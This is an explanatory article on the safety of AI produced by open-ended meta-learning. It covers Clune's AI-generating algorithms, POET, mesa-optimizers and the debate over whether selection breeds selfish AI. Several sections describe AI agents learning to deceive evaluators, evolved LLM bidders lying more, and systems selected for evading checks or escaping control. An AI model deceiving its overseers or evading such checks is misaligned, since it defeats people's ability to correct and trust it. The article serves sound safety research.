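# Safety and controllability of AI produced by open-ended meta-learning

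## What open-ended meta-learning is and where its agents' goals come from

Open-ended meta-learning is an approach to artificial intelligence in which an automatic search produces systems that learn. Engineers usually choose a learning system's structure, its learning rule and the tasks it practises on, but in meta-learning an algorithm makes some of those choices. An open-ended search is meant to keep producing new and varied results with no single final target, as biological evolution has for billions of years. Some researchers hope that combining the two, with enough computing power, could produce general AI, meaning AI about as capable as people or more so. The people who start such a search decide little directly about the agents it produces, which raises safety questions about whether the agents would want what their makers intend, whether people could inspect and steer them, and whether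 simulated agents might suffer during the search.

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) set out the most ambitious programme of this kind. Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, proposed building an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA), a search that automatically produces an AI's architecture, learning algorithm and training environments.

### How an outer search produces a learner

Meta-learning runs one loop inside another. Each round of the slower outer loop, the outer search, starts with a learner, such as a neural network with particular wiring and weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does). In the inner loop, the learner is placed in an environment, such as an unfamiliar maze, and improves through its own experience. The outer search then scores it. An evolutionary search discards learners with low scores and copies those with high scores, adding small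 random changes, while a gradient-based search calculates which small adjustment would have raised the score and makes it. The next round starts with a slightly different learner, and the cycle may repeat many thousands of times.

Let φ stand for everything about the learner that the outer search controls, and R(φ, T) for the score the learner earns on task T after it has had a chance to learn. The outer search looks for the φ with the highest average R(φ, T) over many tasks. This objective favors picking up new tasks quickly more than being good at any particular one.

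The two loops are easy to tell apart in recurrent neural networks, which carry internal activity forward from one moment to the next. The outer search sets the weights, which in the standard version stay fixed for the agent's whole lifetime. The agent still improves during that lifetime because its changing activity stores what it has learned so far. The outer search, rather than an engineer, produced the rule by which the agent learns, and that rule is encoded in the weights. Clune reports that on simple tasks such networks learned when to explore and when to exploit what they already knew. In a more conservative kind of meta-learning, people keep a standard learning rule and use the outer search only to find good starting weights for it.

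The outer loop is slow and wasteful, but if all goes well, it produces an inner learner that is fast and efficient. Clune models this on evolution, which used an enormous amount of trial and error to produce brains that can learn from a handful of examples.

### Clune's three pillars

The first of Clune's three pillars is learned architectures. Programs that search for good network designs already existed in 2019, and some of their designs had beaten the best human ones on standard image-recognition tests. The second pillar is learned learning algorithms, of the kind just described. Clune counted a lot of older work as progress on both pillars.

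The third pillar, generating environments, had received far less attention, and Clune thought it the hardest. An agent that learns to learn needs many tasks, in an order it can cope with, and writing them by hand would take a very long time. An AI-GA would therefore generate the tasks too, including the reward function that defines success in each. In a complete AI-GA, people would write the rule that decides which environments are worth having, but not the measure of success inside them.

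The rule could score a world by how intelligent its inhabitants become, but Clune expected this to fail even if somebody could define intelligence. In an example he borrows from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, a breeder who starts with bacteria and selects for IQ scores gets no signal until something with roughly a child's mind exists. Worse, a measure of progress towards an ambitious goal is often misleading early on. The microwave oven, for example, came from work on radar, not from attempts to make stoves faster. Aiming at a stated task (Clune's "target-task approach") can work when the agent is already close to solving it. For general AI, he preferred an open-ended search that keeps inventing challenges and solving them, and he expected general intelligence to eventually be one of the solutions. He said he did not know what the rule should be, but his tentative suggestion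 was to favour worlds where agents from earlier worlds learn faster than beginners and still have something to learn.

### POET, a worked example

Wang, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built a small working version of the third pillar. Their agents are simulated two-legged walkers that cross two-dimensional obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. A walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or straining its motors, and loses 100 for falling over. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

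The run starts with one flat course and one untrained walker. POET then repeats three operations:

1. It makes new courses by randomly altering old ones. A course may have offspring only once its own walker scores 200 on it, and a new course survives only if the walker it inherits scores between 50 and 300 there, so that it is neither hopeless nor trivial. Courses unlike the existing ones get priority.
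2. It trains each walker on its own course. The training method tries 512 slightly perturbed versions of the walker's network and shifts the weights towards the perturbations that scored well.
3. It tries walkers out on one another's courses, and replaces the resident if a visitor does better.

In the main experiment, POET kept up to 20 courses active at a time, retiring the oldest. Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

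The third operation, transfer, mattered most. In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until, after several hundred rounds of training, it learned to stand and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it settled at 349 points, compared with 309 for the shuffling walker after the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues turned transfers off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest class.

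They also took three courses that POET had invented and solved, one each with wide gaps, rugged ground and high stumps, and trained new walkers directly on them with the same training method. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers learned to move forward a little and then freeze in front of the obstacle, since standing still carries no penalty and a fall loses 100 points. A step-by-step curriculum leading straight to the target did better, but it also fell short on the harder courses. The comparison favours POET somewhat, because the researchers chose the test courses from those it had already solved. The results are therefore good evidence that an open-ended search can solve courses that direct training cannot, but weaker evidence that it can solve courses chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues grant that POET cannot guarantee reaching a chosen target, though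 they suggest it may still be the more promising approach in some kinds of environment.

POET is far from a complete AI-GA. People chose the walker's architecture, training method and scoring formula in advance. A walker's weights do not change while it walks, so it does not learn within its lifetime. The courses vary only in a few numbers, such as the width of a gap. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up paper, says the original still had trouble balancing creativity and optimization, an old problem in the field.

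### The manual path, and the programme in 2026

Clune contrasted his proposal with what he called the manual path, which he thought most of the field was following. On that path, researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one (he listed dozens, from attention mechanisms to planning algorithms), and then some group works out how to combine them into one machine. He thought combining them might need something like an Apollo programme. To support his own approach, he cited the history of computer vision, where researchers spent decades designing feature detectors by hand and then, from about 2012, found that networks that learned their own features did better. He judged, with high uncertainty, that the AI-GA route was more likely to reach general AI first, but he expected the manual path to produce more useful systems in the meantime. He also allowed that a few building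 blocks might be enough, though he thought a system that learned everything from a few simple principles would look more like an AI-GA than like a product of the manual path.

He objected to people calling this an "evolutionary approach". He cites evolution on Earth as proof that some algorithm can produce general intelligence, but the outer search can use any method that improves learners based on their results, including gradient methods and Bayesian optimization (a statistical way of choosing which option to try next). His objection was also tactical, because many machine-learning researchers had dismissed evolutionary methods and might reject the idea by association. In the broad sense, an "evolved agent" is any agent shaped by an outer search, whether or not the search imitates biology.

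By 2026 parts of the programme exist as working systems. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, a coding agent rewrites its own code. Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, treats "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" as the same thing, and he has co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to pursue it. In its launch statement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company puts its hopes in AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms. It released its first model, a laptop coding model named Flint, in October 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, the research system behind Flint works in a loop, in which it comes up with an idea, implements it, tests it and uses the result to choose its next experiment. The system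 also searched for Flint's architecture. Because Flint had a known purpose, coding on local hardware, it is closer to Clune's target-task approach than to an open-ended search.

### Three levels of objectives

When an outer search produces an AI, the AI's "goal" can mean at least three things, which *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes. The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter wants, which usually includes nobody being harmed. The *explicit incentive* is the pressure that actually drives the search, determined by what it scores, keeps and copies. The *agent's goals* ("agent incentives" in the paper) are whatever the inner learner comes to pursue. Goal divergence is a gap between the agent's goals and either of the other two.

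In ordinary training, the explicit incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the incentive is closer to a guess about which pressures will produce the desired result somewhere among many others. An experimenter hoping for general intelligence might reward only survival and replication. Ecoffet and colleagues compare such an incentive to the rules of an economy, which shape what people produce without specifying any product.

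POET shows the first two levels clearly. Its designers hoped for endless invention. The explicit incentive consisted of points for moving forward on each course and rules for which courses survive. It is doubtful that the walkers have goals at all, since each is a small network that turns 24 sensor readings into four motor commands.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinctions under other names, and Ecoffet and colleagues partly adapted theirs from it. It calls the training process the *base optimizer*, and the criterion this process uses to choose between systems the *base objective*, which is the explicit incentive. Sometimes the system that training finds is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well by a standard represented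 inside it. The paper calls such a system a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below", and its internal standard the *mesa-objective*. The outer alignment problem is to make the base objective match the designer's intention, and the inner alignment problem is to make the mesa-objective match the base objective.

"Mesa-objective" and "agent's goals" are close in meaning, but the second is broader. An agent's goals include anything a learning agent in effect pursues, while a mesa-objective exists only if the system runs an internal search, which is a claim about how it works rather than how it behaves. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought no existing system produced dangerous mesa-optimizers, and they named work on meta-learned recurrent networks as the research closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any kind.

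They also give a reason to expect inner optimizers from varied environments, in the form of a toy model. Suppose the outer search has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the remaining possibilities, and must prepare an agent for N situations that each need a different policy. Building an agent able to do x bits of searching for itself, in whatever situation it meets, costs f(x). The outer search spreads the rest over all N situations, so each situation gets

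(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. One more bit of inner search is worth buying as long as it costs the outer search less than N bits. With a single situation that is seldom a bargain, and with a million it nearly always is. The model leaves out a great deal, as its makers say, but an open-ended search exists to multiply situations, so if the model is even roughly right, N is large by design.

None of this establishes what goal an inner optimizer will pursue. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same score, so the outer search, which selects only on score, cannot distinguish them. The two agents behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

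Humans are the standard real-world example. The explicit incentive of natural selection is, roughly, inclusive genetic fitness, which is how far an organism spreads its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Evolution had no designer and so no ideal objective, but Ecoffet and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that it was meant to produce beneficial general intelligence. The agents' goals are what people actually want, and few people want to spread their genes for its own sake.

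No animal can work out how a meal will affect its descendants, but where food was scarce, animals that felt hunger and acted on it left more descendants than those that did not. Hunger was thus a proxy for fitness. So was a liking for sugar, since sweetness was a fair sign of energy when it came mostly from fruit and honey. Sugar is now cheap and widely available, but the liking has not changed. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Contraception separates desire from fitness even more clearly. Sexual desire evolved because it led fairly reliably to children, but couples using birth control can satisfy it without having any.

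Selection acts on genes, between generations. Within a lifetime, a person's desires guide their choices, and nothing checks those choices against fitness. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that after training, a system's behavior depends on what is inside it and no longer on the base objective. They add that most organisms, such as plants, only carry out responses that evolution has already tuned, and have no objective of their own that could diverge from fitness. They offer the comparison with evolution as an illustration and to some extent an existence proof, and say in a footnote that they do not expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny.

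## The view that this route is more dangerous than building AI by hand

Much of the case for this view comes from Clune, who wants the work to go ahead. In the paper that proposed AI-GAs, he wrote that the chance of an abrupt, unexpected success "makes AI-GA research more dangerous" than the manual path. He also thought the resulting AI would be less likely to share human values, and that people would probably understand it less well. As of 2026, Clune has his own company pursuing the idea and still writes that open-ended algorithms carry unique risks because they are creative and can surprise people.

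A hand-built AI could also turn out badly, so each argument for this view has to show that open-ended search makes matters worse, though not that it creates a new kind of problem. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, a digest of AI safety research, expected open-ended search to need much the same safety work as AI made by deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by trial and error on a reward), with differences only in difficulty. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, left open whether evolutionary methods raise different safety concerns from the rest of machine learning.

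### Sudden success

Clune considered this the largest ethical concern unique to AI-GAs. The argument has three premises:

1. An open-ended search does little of interest until it has the right building blocks and enough computing power, and then it takes off.
2. Nobody knows the full list of building blocks, so the person who adds the last one does not know that it is the last.
3. Once the search has taken off, it can reach general AI before anyone looks at the results.

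If all three hold, someone could create a powerful AI without having prepared for it. That is harder to do by accident when a team builds the AI part by part.

Clune pictures a scientist who starts an experiment, goes to sleep and wakes up to find that it has created sentient life. The argument doesn't depend on sentience, since a very capable system that felt nothing would be just as surprising. He adds that no amount of computing power spent on recognising images, playing Go or generating text would have such a result. Text generation was a poor example, at least for capability, because the leading general-purpose systems of 2026 grew out of models that learned to generate text.

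Whether such searches take off abruptly is an empirical question, and so far the only evidence comes from small systems. In POET, one ingredient, transferring agents between courses, made a great difference, but the full system still only produced better walkers. The strongest evidence against an abrupt take-off would be agents' abilities rising a little at each step as researchers ran the same search with more computing power or added ingredients one at a time. If small runs also predicted large ones well, researchers would have a fair idea of when they were getting close to powerful AI.

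Clune thought a sudden take-off was unlikely any time soon and expected to see signs of much progress first. The Alignment Newsletter highlighted the possibility in its summary of his paper, but a comment below the summary describes a gentler scenario. The search produces gradually better learning algorithms, and people get better at adapting them to real tasks. At some point one of these systems tries to deceive its makers and fails, and they either fix the problem or stop using the approach. This scenario assumes that the first systems to attempt deception will be bad at it. It would be much less plausible if the first attempt anyone caught had already gone unnoticed for a long time.

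The premise about speed depends on how long the search takes to go from its first impressive agent to a dangerous one, compared with how often people check on it. If that took months, a dangerous agent could surprise the experimenters overnight only if they had been paying very little attention.

### Less control over values

Clune also argues that an AI-GA is less likely than a team building AI by hand to produce an AI with human-compatible values. His reasoning is that people have a better chance of giving an AI the values they want when they choose more of its design themselves. In an AI-GA, they leave most choices to the search, including what counts as success in each training world.

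The search makes these choices by definition. The premise that people have more say over a system's values when they choose more of its design is an empirical claim. It would be wrong if hand-designed systems strayed from their makers' intentions as often as equally capable systems produced by a search.

Commenting on Clune's paper in the Alignment Newsletter, Shah thought the AI-GA programme closely mirrored the way mesa-optimizers arise, except that an AI-GA is supposed to produce a powerful inner optimizer. Someone training an ordinary network might hope to avoid the inner alignment problem by never producing such an optimizer, but an AI-GA that didn't produce one would have failed.

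### Steering through incentives

Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended search, who sets its incentives, to a regulator who sets the rules of an economy, or to an organisation that allocates research funds. They argue that designers who can influence a product only indirectly will find it harder to make that product safe.

Directly stated objectives go wrong too. Lehman recalls an early attempt by Karl Sims to evolve virtual creatures that could walk. Sims rewarded forward motion, and the search produced tall, rigid bodies that moved forward by falling over. The usual remedy, according to Lehman, is to patch the scoring formula and run the search again, perhaps several times, since each patch may open another loophole. In simulation this requires little except time and patience. It works because the formula describes the desired behaviour, so a bad result usually shows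 what the formula left out.

Suppose that a search rewards only survival and copying, and that after a very long run its most intelligent agents turn out to be habitual liars. The incentive contains nothing about lying, so it has no faulty part to correct. The designer could add a penalty for lies, but this needs a reliable lie detector, and the search would then favour any agent that could evade it. Or the designer could change the world so that lying helps agents less. But this would alter the starting conditions, and Ecoffet and colleagues warn that even subtle changes to these may affect everything that follows. The next run might produce honest agents, more skilful liars, or nothing intelligent at all. With only one or two such runs, it would be hard to tell whether the change was responsible.

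Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, add that corrections can go out of date because the agents and their worlds keep changing. A constraint that worked early in the run may do nothing later.

An experiment with language models shows on a small scale how an incentive can affect something that isn't part of its terms. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of twenty agents that answered arithmetic questions. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their standing instructions. In one market, each agent started with 1,000 units of currency, received 100 for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for every token (roughly, a piece of a word) it wrote. The average agent at the start wrote 309 tokens per question, so it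 lost about 209 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth. A new agent replaced each bankrupt one, using a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors.

After 25 rounds, average use had fallen to 160 tokens, as one would expect. Accuracy also fell, from 37% to 10%, although the market did not price it. Some evolved instructions included lines such as "Silence is mandatory", and the model does badly at this kind of arithmetic when it can't write out its working. The agents could not have gamed the rules on purpose, because they did not know the rules or get any feedback. In a comparison population where Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random, accuracy, if anything, rose.

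The experiment used a task in which the link between writing more and answering correctly was already well established, and a designer who spotted the problem could simply have priced accuracy. In a second market, where tokens were free and a wrong answer cost 500 units, accuracy reached 94%. The experiment is good evidence that selection can change traits nobody priced, but it doesn't show that such changes are hard to reverse. Supporting the indirectness argument would require cases where the designer doesn't know which traits are linked.

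It also needs the results of an open-ended search to be hard to predict from its incentives. Sheth and colleagues treat this as part of the definition of open-endedness. Let M_t be an observer's model of the system after watching it up to time t, and let L(M_t, A) be the error that this model makes in predicting a product A. A system is novel if, for any later time t′, there is a still later time t* at which the expected error is larger:

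E[L(M_t, A_t′)] < E[L(M_t, A_t*)]

So anyone who stops watching at time t will eventually meet products that are harder to predict. But the definition also requires the system to be learnable, which means that an observer who keeps watching until t′ predicts the product at t* better than one who stopped at t. A diligent observer may therefore be able to keep up. Harm is also not part of the definition, since POET's obstacle courses could be endlessly surprising without hurting anybody.

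Whether designers can steer such a process is an empirical question, and Ecoffet and colleagues found mixed evidence from nature. An attempt to breed bees that would make more honey led to "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in to solve. But breeders also turned wolves into dogs, and produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. Breeders produced the foxes by selecting individual animals for a particular trait, whereas releasing the toads was an intervention in a whole ecosystem, which is closer to what the designer of an open-ended search does.

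Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest a more direct test. Researchers could run a search for a while, split it into several copies that differ only in their random numbers, and see how far they drift apart. If the copies ended up with similar agents, and changing an incentive moved them all in the same direction, designers would have much more control than the argument implies.

### Competitive worlds

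A designer who wants to copy what worked on Earth may copy the violence as well. Clune worries about worlds that are "red in tooth and claw", and the argument runs as follows:

1. In some competitive worlds, agents that deceive or attack others survive and multiply better than agents that don't.
2. Competitive worlds produce general AI faster than gentler ones, or developers believe that they do.
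3. Some developers will choose the faster method despite its risks.

On this view, somebody will probably create an AI with the vices of its world, among which Clune lists hatred, jealousy and cunning. (Such worlds might also involve a great deal of suffering for the agents in them.) A designer could create such an AI without being reckless, because they may not realise what the incentives encourage. Clune says that researchers are routinely surprised by what their systems do. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand accounts that he helped to write, has many examples of evolving programs that subverted their makers' intentions or exposed unrecognised bugs. Because these are striking stories, they show that such surprises happen in many laboratories but not how often.

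Some evidence from robots suggests that evolution can favour deception. *After 150 years of watching*, an article on using artificial agents to study behaviour, describes experiments in which Floreano and colleagues evolved simple communication between robots, varying how closely related the robots were and how well they could signal. Deceptive strategies could emerge even at this low level of complexity. But *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* reports that evolving swarms can also arrive at cooperation, including altruism that puts the individual robot at a disadvantage but helps its relatives. Whether deception or cooperation evolves seems to depend a good deal on how far the agents' interests overlap.

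In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models compete for contracts. Two agents bid for a job, each with a private description of its real abilities, and a client chose between them based only on their public statements. Each agent then reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once. When the original instructions did not mention deception, the six models won at most 10% of their bids before the rewrite and between 20% and 48% after it. The share of conversational turns containing deception also rose for every model, by 12 to 20 percentage points.

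This fits Clune's worry, but the models said at least one false thing in 84% to 94% of sessions even before any rewriting. The agents also learned from their own experience instead of being selected by a search from a population, and they began with habits from their makers' training, which an AI-GA's agents would not have. Ying and colleagues did find that agents could win when told to evolve towards honesty. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract that way, with deception in only about 40% of its turns. By the paper's own count, however, it made more separate deceptive claims per session than unguided agents did.

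The premise that competition favours vice would be much weaker if honest and peaceful agents regularly did as well as dishonest and violent ones in competitive worlds, over long runs and without special help from the designer. The claim that competition is faster is easier to test in principle, because researchers could give a competitive and a cooperative version of the same search equal computing power and compare the results. POET is weak evidence against that claim, because its walkers never met on a course and the system still kept inventing and solving new challenges. However, a finding that competition is no faster would remove the temptation to use it only if developers believed the finding, since Clune's argument applies even if they only think competition is faster.

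Competition could lead developers to take the risk, and AI companies say openly that they feel pressure to keep up. Fortune (2026) reports that after Anthropic loosened its safety policy, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models while competitors pressed ahead. A joint statement from AI leaders, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, which Clark reprints in full, describes "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries not to slow down alone. These statements are about the pace of development, so applying them to the choice between a safer and a more dangerous training method requires a further, though small, inference. The best evidence against that inference would be a leading developer that knowingly declined to use a faster, riskier method while its rivals used it.

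### A system nobody built

Clune's last argument starts from a remark by the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." People who assemble a machine piece by piece know roughly what each piece is for. In an AI-GA, the search produces the pieces, so the result is more likely to be a very large black box. People are therefore less likely to notice a problem with it before they rely on it.

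The training worlds may be no easier to understand than the agents. Clune describes Generative Teaching Networks, in which one neural network learns to produce training data for another. People found the images it made unrecognisable, yet a student network trained on them learned to recognise real handwritten digits four times faster than with real examples. Someone inspecting those images could not have worked out what the student was learning.

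How much the argument matters depends on what the search can change. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* distinguishes a search that adjusts a few understandable settings in human-written code from one that designs the inner algorithm. In the second case, the inner algorithm might be planning ahead or learning from rewards without anyone knowing. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that existing methods for interpreting neural networks are often specific to particular architectures and need a lot of manual analysis, so each new architecture could mean starting over. They compare the task to reverse-engineering the human brain, which neuroscientists have not managed to do.

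Clune conceded that hand-designed networks might become so opaque as they grow that it would hardly matter if an AI-GA's were worse. The networks of 2019 were already very hard to understand, though he called them tiny and simple compared with what general AI would probably need. He also thought that an AI-GA could help people understand intelligence in the long run, because it would produce many different minds to compare. But that might take years, and he thought the critical thing for safety was how well people understand AI around the time it first becomes very powerful.

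The argument from opacity rests on the premise that people understand systems they design better than systems they find through search. Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving teams equal time to study a hand-designed system and a searched one with similar abilities, then asking them to predict how each will behave in unfamiliar situations. If the predictions were equally accurate for both systems, the argument would give no reason to prefer building AI by hand.

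## The view that human selection keeps evolving AI domesticated, and the biologists' reply

Clune worried that agents could acquire vices in harsh simulated worlds. Competition between companies selling AI systems could also produce selfish AI, without anyone running an open-ended search, if it works like natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that this competition probably will produce selfish AI. The philosophers and biologists who have since written about this disagree mainly about which kinds of selection make agents selfish. Their disagreement matters for AI-GAs too, because an outer search is a form of selection.

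### Hendrycks's argument

In a standard formulation by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection operates wherever three conditions hold: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will meet all three. Companies and armed forces will want different agents for different jobs. Developers will build new agents from old ones, or at least reuse their architectures and training data, so later agents will resemble earlier ones enough to meet the second condition even if no agent reproduces. People will copy the agents that do well and abandon the rest.

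Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs leaves more descendants than one that cares for all cubs, so caring for all cubs would not last long among lions. For AI, he imagines some companies telling their agents never to break the law and others telling theirs only to avoid getting caught. The second kind of agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it won't be caught, so it will win some contests that the first loses, and competitors will copy it. One careful developer cannot prevent this by building an altruistic agent, because less careful developers will build agents that outcompete it.

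So the argument needs selection to be strong enough to overcome safety measures, and it needs selection to favour selfishness. Lewontin's conditions establish neither. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. In a form close to the one used by Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, it is

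change in average z = Cov(f / f̄, z) + E[z′ − z]

Here z is the trait, f is an individual's fitness (how much it reproduces), f̄ is the average fitness, and z′ is the average trait among an individual's offspring. The first term is positive if individuals with more of the trait reproduce more. The second term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, with each parent weighted by how much it reproduces. When z is selfishness, the first term is positive if selfish agents are copied more than others. That depends on who or what does the copying, which the equation does not specify.

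### Who controls reproduction

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) grant that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs in a kennel do too. In their view, Hendrycks starts from a broad definition of natural selection, which includes deliberate breeding, and then draws conclusions that follow only from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Hendrycks had set the distinction aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it is crucial for predicting which traits will evolve.

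Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test most house cats are only partly domesticated, since they choose their own mates. Dog breeders killed animals that attacked people, or at least didn't breed from them, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich think AI is in a similar position, because developers decide which systems to build on and release, and can be expected to weed out any that seem deceitful or power-seeking.

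Boudry and Friederich argue only that selfishness and a drive to dominate won't arise by default while people are selecting for other traits. They say that "domesticated" should not be equated with "safe". Some people bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

They also deny that market competition must undo this. Airlines and nuclear power companies compete too, yet they have become much safer because customers and regulators punished accidents. They acknowledge that AI has more uses than a reactor, and therefore many more ways to fail, and that its designers understand it less well. A further difference seems more serious, which is that a plane crash is hard to hide, whereas a customer misled by an AI agent may still be satisfied.

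Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, has modelled what happens when selectors can be fooled. In the model, AIs design their own successors, while people control fitness by deciding how much computing power each AI's descendants receive. Fitness need not rise, but if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of passing on a locked copy of itself, the population's fitness converges on the highest value it can reach. Harris then supposes that an AI's fitness is its genuine usefulness plus a bonus for deceiving its evaluators. Selection then favours both usefulness and deception, even though people fully control which AIs reproduce.

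The result follows fairly directly from the assumption that deception benefits an AI, so the model can't show how often it does so in practice. The model also leaves out communication between AIs and any adjustment of their designs in response to what people do. Still, it weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's replies. They argued that the idea of a selfish AI hiding its motives from its breeders nearly assumes what it is meant to explain, because the AI has to be selfish already. In Harris's model, no AI needs a selfish motive to begin with. A habit of making results look better than they are could spread just because evaluators reward it.

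Boudry and Friederich also argue, in a reply that is harder to dismiss, that deceit would take many generations to build up by Darwinian selection, and that designers could notice it and select against it at any stage. As a remedy, Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on a well-defined task instead of by human judgment. That should help against flattery and false reports, but only if the task measures what people want.

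### Breeders and ecosystems

On 20 April 2026, PNAS published a paper on "evolvable AI" by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They define it as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves evolve, which would fit many AI-GAs. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes breeder selection, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem selection, in which the criteria emerge from an open environment where systems copy themselves and compete. This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral animals, but the three researchers draw a less reassuring conclusion from it.

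Farmers have mostly bred animals and plants for traits such as fur colour, milk taste or cob size, none of which makes them harder to control. Developers, by contrast, will select AI for cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that enables human control", as the biologists put it in a passage that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. They reason that people can control cattle largely because people are far cleverer. If each generation of AI is cleverer than the last, that advantage shrinks, and AI systems become more able to deceive their breeders or escape.

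Dogs don't quite fit this history, because breeders did select them for being easy to control. But nobody has bred an animal more intelligent than its breeder, so domestication offers no example of controlling one. The argument also doesn't show that selection for intelligence must reduce control. Developers can select for obedience at the same time, and the outcome would depend on how strongly they select for it and how well they can measure it.

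The biologists add that imperfect control makes matters worse. Antibiotics that kill most of a bacterial population leave the resistant ones to multiply, and a check that stops most AI systems from copying themselves would likewise leave the ones best at evading it. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they expect such selection wherever control over reproduction is imperfect. It doesn't require great intelligence, since even the rabies virus, which has no brain, manipulates the mammals it infects. The argument does depend on systems that evade the check leaving descendants. If developers caught each escaped copy before it could spread, selection would not favor the ability to escape.

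### Benchmarks and chess programs

Boudry replied in PNAS in July. He had already made the case at greater length in his essay, a version of which Quillette published in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He agrees that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is useful, but denies that current research is moving from one to the other.

The main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own code. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe it as edging closer to an ecosystem, since its agents improve the skill they use to produce new agents. Boudry points out that an agent's chance of having offspring depends largely on how well it solves two sets of programming problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot, both chosen by people. He contrasts this with Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.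 Nobody scores these programs, and over many generations they have evolved parasites, parasites of parasites, and deception.

Boudry seems right about the Darwin Gödel Machine, and by the same standard POET is also a form of breeding, since its designers wrote the scoring formula and the rules for which courses survive. But an AI-GA that rewarded only survival and replication would be more like Tierra. The AI-GA's agents would reproduce on their own, and nobody would select them for obedience. Boudry and Friederich argue that these two features, reproductive autonomy and blind selection, make evolution truly Darwinian.

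They also discuss a case of this kind, Robotic Park, which the computer scientist Pedro Domingos invented. Millions of robots fight inside an enormous wall for control of the factory that builds their offspring, and become smarter and deadlier as they do. People control the wall, but Boudry and Friederich still treat the park as an example of the selection they fear. An AI-GA's makers could likewise keep their computers sealed and decide which agents to release, but they would be choosing among agents that blind selection had shaped. So the domestication argument is reassuring about an open-ended search only to the extent that people select for the traits they want while it runs. (Whether they could design a world that does this for them is a separate question.)

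Even where people do set the benchmark, they may set the wrong one. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, show what follows in a simple mathematical model. Each generation, the environment takes one of two states, the first with probability p. Individuals bet on the first state with probability f, and only those that bet correctly have offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if f equals p, and for any other f the growth it loses per generation is

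R(f) = p log(p / f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − f))

Suppose agents generate variants of themselves and keep the ones an evaluator rates highest, but the evaluator aims at the wrong value of f. The agents' measured performance improves while their true loss never disappears, and generating more variants only brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner. If p were 0.9 and the evaluator aimed at 0.6, a lineage that matched that target exactly would lose about 0.23 per generation, growing roughly 20% more slowly than it could. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the population, but Lo and Zhao warn that this may be slow. None of this makes the agents selfish, so it is compatible with Boudry's position, but a breeder with a powerful search and a poor benchmark may be worse off than one with a weak search.

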